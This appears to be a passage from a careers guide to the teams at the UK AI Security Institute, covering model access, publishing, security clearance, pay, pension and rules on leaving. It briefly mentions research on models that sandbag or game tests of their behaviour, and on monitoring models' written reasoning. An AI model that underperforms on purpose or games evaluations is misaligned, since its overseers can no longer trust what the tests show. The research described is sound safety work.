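**Developers could stop cooperating.** They still give AISI access to their models voluntarily. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers over model access as one of the gaps in British policy. In its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to develop good practice with companies. It isn't asking for the power to impose requirements.

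This is a weakness, because a company has most reason to refuse access when it expects a bad result. So far, though, OpenAI has let AISI test its strongest models and publish unflattering findings about them. If access ended, teams that depend on unreleased models would lose the most. Model Transparency could continue its experiments on open-weight models, and Societal Impacts could study systems that the public already uses.

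Testing a model doesn't make it safer, and a test just before release may come too late to change much. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November. According to Thesis9, OpenAI did launch the model with tighter cyber safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted fuller access. A few days might be enough to decide who gets access, but they are hardly enough to retrain a model, and OpenAI may have planned the restrictions anyway.

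AISI also acknowledges that some risks now appear during development, well before a model is released. This makes earlier access more important and favours work that changes how developers build and monitor models. Someone who accepts the objection could look for posts where researchers help to fix the problems they find, and ask at interview for an example of something a developer changed because of the team's work.

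**Societal harms can be serious without being catastrophic.** The formula gives Societal Impacts a low score if only catastrophic risk counts. But fraud, manipulation and unhealthy dependence on chatbots affect many people now, and wanting to reduce them is a good reason to join the team. A weaker argument for joining is that a society full of persuasive and inaccurate AI systems might respond badly to every other risk. That argument has several uncertain steps, and similar reasoning could justify work on almost any social problem.

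## What each team does for a later career

### What every team offers

Some career benefits of working at AISI are the same in every team. Staff can use several developers' models before release and have plenty of computing power. They see how officials use or ignore technical evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* also lists five days for learning and development, a yearly training stipend and money for conferences.

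AISI's access to models is unusual because it covers more than one company. A researcher at OpenAI knows OpenAI's models very well but rarely sees a competitor's unreleased one, whereas AISI's researchers can compare models from different companies. For example, one project that the Model Transparency team suggests to applicants uses the written-out reasoning of several companies' models to find out which are easiest to monitor.

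Experience with Inspect is useful elsewhere too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the US.

AISI can lose its early access, though. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days, but a longer gap would have made its staff's experience less distinctive, especially in the teams that test models before release.

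### Published work

People leaving a research job need work they can show their next employer. Members of the Red Team and Model Transparency can do this most easily, because both teams publish. Model Transparency's recent projects include a study of sandbagging and one of open-weight models that game tests of their behaviour.

CAST and Societal Impacts also have public work. The institute's home page features the persuasion study from *Science* next to a comparison of models' cyber skills. In that comparison, two recent open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

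Chem Bio is different because AISI withholds the details of its dual-use science. In its advert for the team, AISI promises to share findings with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, but doesn't mention the public. It does offer "opportunities to publish", so team members may be able to write about safer subjects, such as how to design a fair test. But a biologist could leave after three years with excellent work that she can't make public.

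Having few published papers would hurt a Chem Bio member most when applying for a university job, where the hiring committee reads papers. It would matter less in government, where the interviewers may have read her reports. Anyone hoping to return to academia may want to ask what the team's members have published in the past two years.

The risk modelling team is harder to judge. A good risk model could make a good paper, but AISI would probably not publish one that explained in detail how to cause harm.

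### What clearance is worth later

Chem Bio staff must hold DV clearance, which partly makes up for the team's secrecy if they later move to another government job. The new employer can ask UKSV to transfer the clearance, which could save months of vetting.

The clearance lapses when its holder leaves, but another employer can have it reinstated for a new cleared role. *Aftercare and existing clearances*, UKSV's guidance from 2024, sets three conditions for a transfer:

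- The clearance is no more than 10 years old for SC, or 7 for DV.
- The person has spent no more than 12 months between the two employers.
- If there was a gap, the person has not lived abroad for more than 6 months.

The new employer can also set a shorter limit on the age of a clearance. Someone who moved from Chem Bio to a defence laboratory after a few months could probably keep DV, while someone who spent a year at a company in San Francisco would have to start again. If the new job needs only SC, the employer can ask for the SC part of a DV clearance.

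Clearance is worth very little outside government and its contractors. *United Kingdom Security Vetting* forbids holders to disclose their level online. DV holders must also complete a security form every year and report changes such as a new partner or lodger. Choosing a team for its clearance makes little sense for someone who doesn't already expect to stay in national security.

### Contacts and later employers

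The table lists the people each team is likely to meet and some employers who might value the experience. The employers are guesses based on each team's work, not a record of where former staff went.

| Team | Outside contacts | Possible later employers |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | National Cyber Security Centre, security firms | Cyber agencies, security companies, developers' security teams |
| Chem Bio | Biosecurity and defence bodies, biologists | AI Biosecurity Lab, health and defence agencies, biotechnology companies |
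| Red Team | Developers' safeguards and safety teams | AI developers, independent testing groups |
| Model Transparency | Developers' safety teams, outside research groups | AI developers, alignment non-profits, universities |
| Risk modelling | Developers' risk staff, national security officials | Regulators, think tanks, developers' policy teams |
| Societal Impacts | Academic social scientists | Universities, think tanks, other government departments |

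The Red Team and Model Transparency have the closest links with developers. AISI's specialists in attacking models work closely with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Model Transparency helps developers improve their alignment tests and may also work with METR and FAR, two non-profit research groups. People at these organisations see the researcher's work directly, which is better than reading about it in a CV. These contacts are less useful to someone who thinks working for a developer is wrong.

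CAST's and Chem Bio's contacts are mostly inside the state. AISI is a partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, together with the intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) (Markson, 2024, *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*). A team's researchers may not all meet these partners, so it is worth asking who came to the team's last few meetings.

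Three schemes from the Treasury's October package could create jobs for people with this experience. The AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100m of government money, is the clearest case. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will be an independent non-profit and will work with Dstl and the UK Health Security Agency. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200m more, mostly as credits for using their models, which can't pay salaries. The lab will first work on early detection of threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Chem Bio's staff know the subject, but they mainly test models, and the lab will want people who can build things.

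The other two schemes are closer to CAST's work. The National Cyber Shield (£60m) will use AI agents to improve Britain's cyber defences, and a new vulnerability centre (£70m) will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. HM Treasury does not name the employer for either, but £25m of the Shield's money is a challenge fund for British AI and cyber security innovators, so some of the jobs will probably be at private companies. All three schemes are too new to plan a career around.

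### Pay and pension

The technical teams share one pay range, £65,000 to £145,000, so pay depends much more on an applicant's level than on the team. Model Transparency expected to hire mostly at Level 4, which pays £85,000 to £95,000, and perhaps at Level 5 for exceptional candidates. Level 5 starts at £105,000, so an applicant who could get Level 5 in another team would earn at least £10,000 more than at Level 4 in Model Transparency.

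The salary has two parts, a base and a technical allowance. The allowance is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like, but AISI's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. In the November 2026 bands, Level 5 works out like this:

| Part of the package | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Base salary | £63,165 |
| Technical allowance | £41,835 to £51,835 |
| Total salary | £105,000 to £115,000 |
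| Employer pension contribution (28.97% of base) | About £18,300 |

If the pension contribution applied to the whole salary, it would be at least £30,400. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so a promotion from Level 6 to Level 7 doesn't increase it. AISI has raised base salaries since June without changing total pay, which adds about £1,500 a year to the pension contribution at Level 5.

A private company that contributes 5% of full salary to its employees' pensions would have to pay about £117,400 to match the bottom of Level 5. This comparison is rough because the main civil service scheme promises a pension based on pay and length of service, so its value to a particular person may differ from what the employer contributes.

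Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI pays less than the private sector. AI developers often also give staff shares, which could be worth a great deal or nothing. Pay at non-profits varies too much for a single comparison. Pay in this field changes quickly, so it helps to compare AISI's offer with current adverts for the same kind of work and level of experience.

The allowance could also make it harder to move elsewhere in government. It comes with specialist AI posts, so a Level 5 researcher who took an ordinary civil service job with a similar base salary could lose more than £40,000 a year. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead*, an advert for a non-technical post, offered £54,415 plus a pension contribution of £15,764.

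### Where former staff have gone

Geoffrey Irving has given the fullest public account of leaving AISI. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls the job his favourite so far and says he left for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He planned to start a non-profit for alignment research and to keep advising AISI.

When Irving left Google DeepMind, he expected to give up technical safety research for policy advice, because he thought most of the research he cared about was easier to do at a developer. He now calls that view "a bad take". He thinks safety teams at developers try too narrow a range of ideas, partly because of groupthink, and that outside groups could try others. Some work is still easier at a developer, such as large-scale training experiments or studies that need full access to the newest models' internals.

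Irving's case is good evidence that a researcher can do serious technical work at AISI and continue it elsewhere, but weaker evidence about how AISI affects an ordinary applicant's career. He had already led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, so he didn't need AISI on his CV, and he used the same essay to encourage people to apply. He recommends AISI to people early in their careers, mainly for the mix of research, public service and mentoring.

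Public information about other leavers is thin and mostly concerns leaders. AISI lists Yarin Gal, a professor at Oxford, as a former Research Director. Jade Leung, now Vice-Chair, also advises the government's AI Taskforce. These examples don't show what a CAST engineer or a Chem Bio scientist usually does next. Applicants could spend an hour looking up a team's former members on professional networking sites, though they will probably find too few of those who went into secret work, who have good reason not to mention it.

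### Rules on leaving

Civil servants who want to join a company may need permission first. The government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, updated in October 2025, cover both fixed-term and permanent staff. The rules normally apply for one year after someone leaves, or two years for senior civil servants.

Most staff need to apply only if they meet one of several tests, such as having had any official dealings with the new employer in their last two years, or having seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. A Red Team researcher who had tested an unreleased OpenAI model with OpenAI's staff would meet the first test if she joined OpenAI, and could meet the second if she joined Anthropic. The knowledge that makes her attractive to a developer could therefore also delay the move. Someone in Societal Impacts who had studied only public chatbots might not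 have to apply.

A person who has to apply should not accept or announce the job until the department approves it. The department can require a waiting period, forbid lobbying or keep the person away from certain work, for up to two years after they leave. It can choose to pay them while they wait.

When DSIT's head of AI engineering moved to Anthropic in 2025, the department let them start the day after leaving and imposed no lobbying ban. A deputy director for international AI policy who moved there the same year started 18 days after leaving, but had to avoid dealings with the British government for three months and could not lobby it for Anthropic's benefit for a year. These cases suggest that the rules are a smaller obstacle for engineers than for policy staff, though neither person had an AISI job title and DSIT publishes decisions only for senior staff.

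The rules may soon change. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, opened a public consultation on them in June (Markson, 2026, *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules*). It isn't clear whether they will become stricter or looser. In September Matt Clifford resigned as chair of ARIA, a government research agency, after joining Anthropic, and *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reported that MPs wanted to know how anyone had cleared the conflict of interest. By contrast, the Institute for Government's *Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue* presents reform as part of opening up the civil service.

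### Reorganisations and moves between teams

A team's name, leader or subject may change while a person is on it. Irving helped start a Safety Case Team soon after he arrived, and AISI later split it into several teams. A split can help a researcher's career by creating new team lead posts, but it can also separate them from the manager they joined to work with.

Changes in leadership can have similar effects. When Adam Beaumont, formerly head of AI at GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as director, Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted closer ties with the intelligence agencies. AISI has changed directors again since then. In June it advertised for a Chief Research Officer to lead it jointly with the director and decide its technical priorities. The advertisement, *Chief Research Officer*, offered £230,000 to £240,000, far above the top of the researchers'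 range.

Ministers could also change what AISI is for. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on testing models before release and do more to support British companies that test AI. If ministers agreed, the Red Team and CAST might change more than Societal Impacts. Skills such as designing experiments or building reliable software would still be useful, but expertise in one internal process might not be.

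The type of contract matters too. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes an exception that AISI has used to hire some specialists without the usual open competition. Such exceptions are time-limited. Applicants may want to check whether the post is permanent and whether it would let them apply for jobs open only to existing civil servants.

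AISI's careers page and adverts don't explain how staff change team, or how often they do. Robert Kirk moved from misuse to alignment, so it is possible. The adverts contain a warning to internal candidates about plagiarism, which suggests that existing staff sometimes apply for advertised posts, though the warning may just be standard civil service wording. Joint projects probably help, since they let another team see someone's work before it has a vacancy.

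Vetting makes some moves harder than others. A Red Team researcher without DV would have to get it to join Chem Bio. A Chem Bio researcher who has DV would already hold more clearance than most other teams ask for. The Institute for Government points out that existing civil servants who fail vetting cannot take up the new post either.
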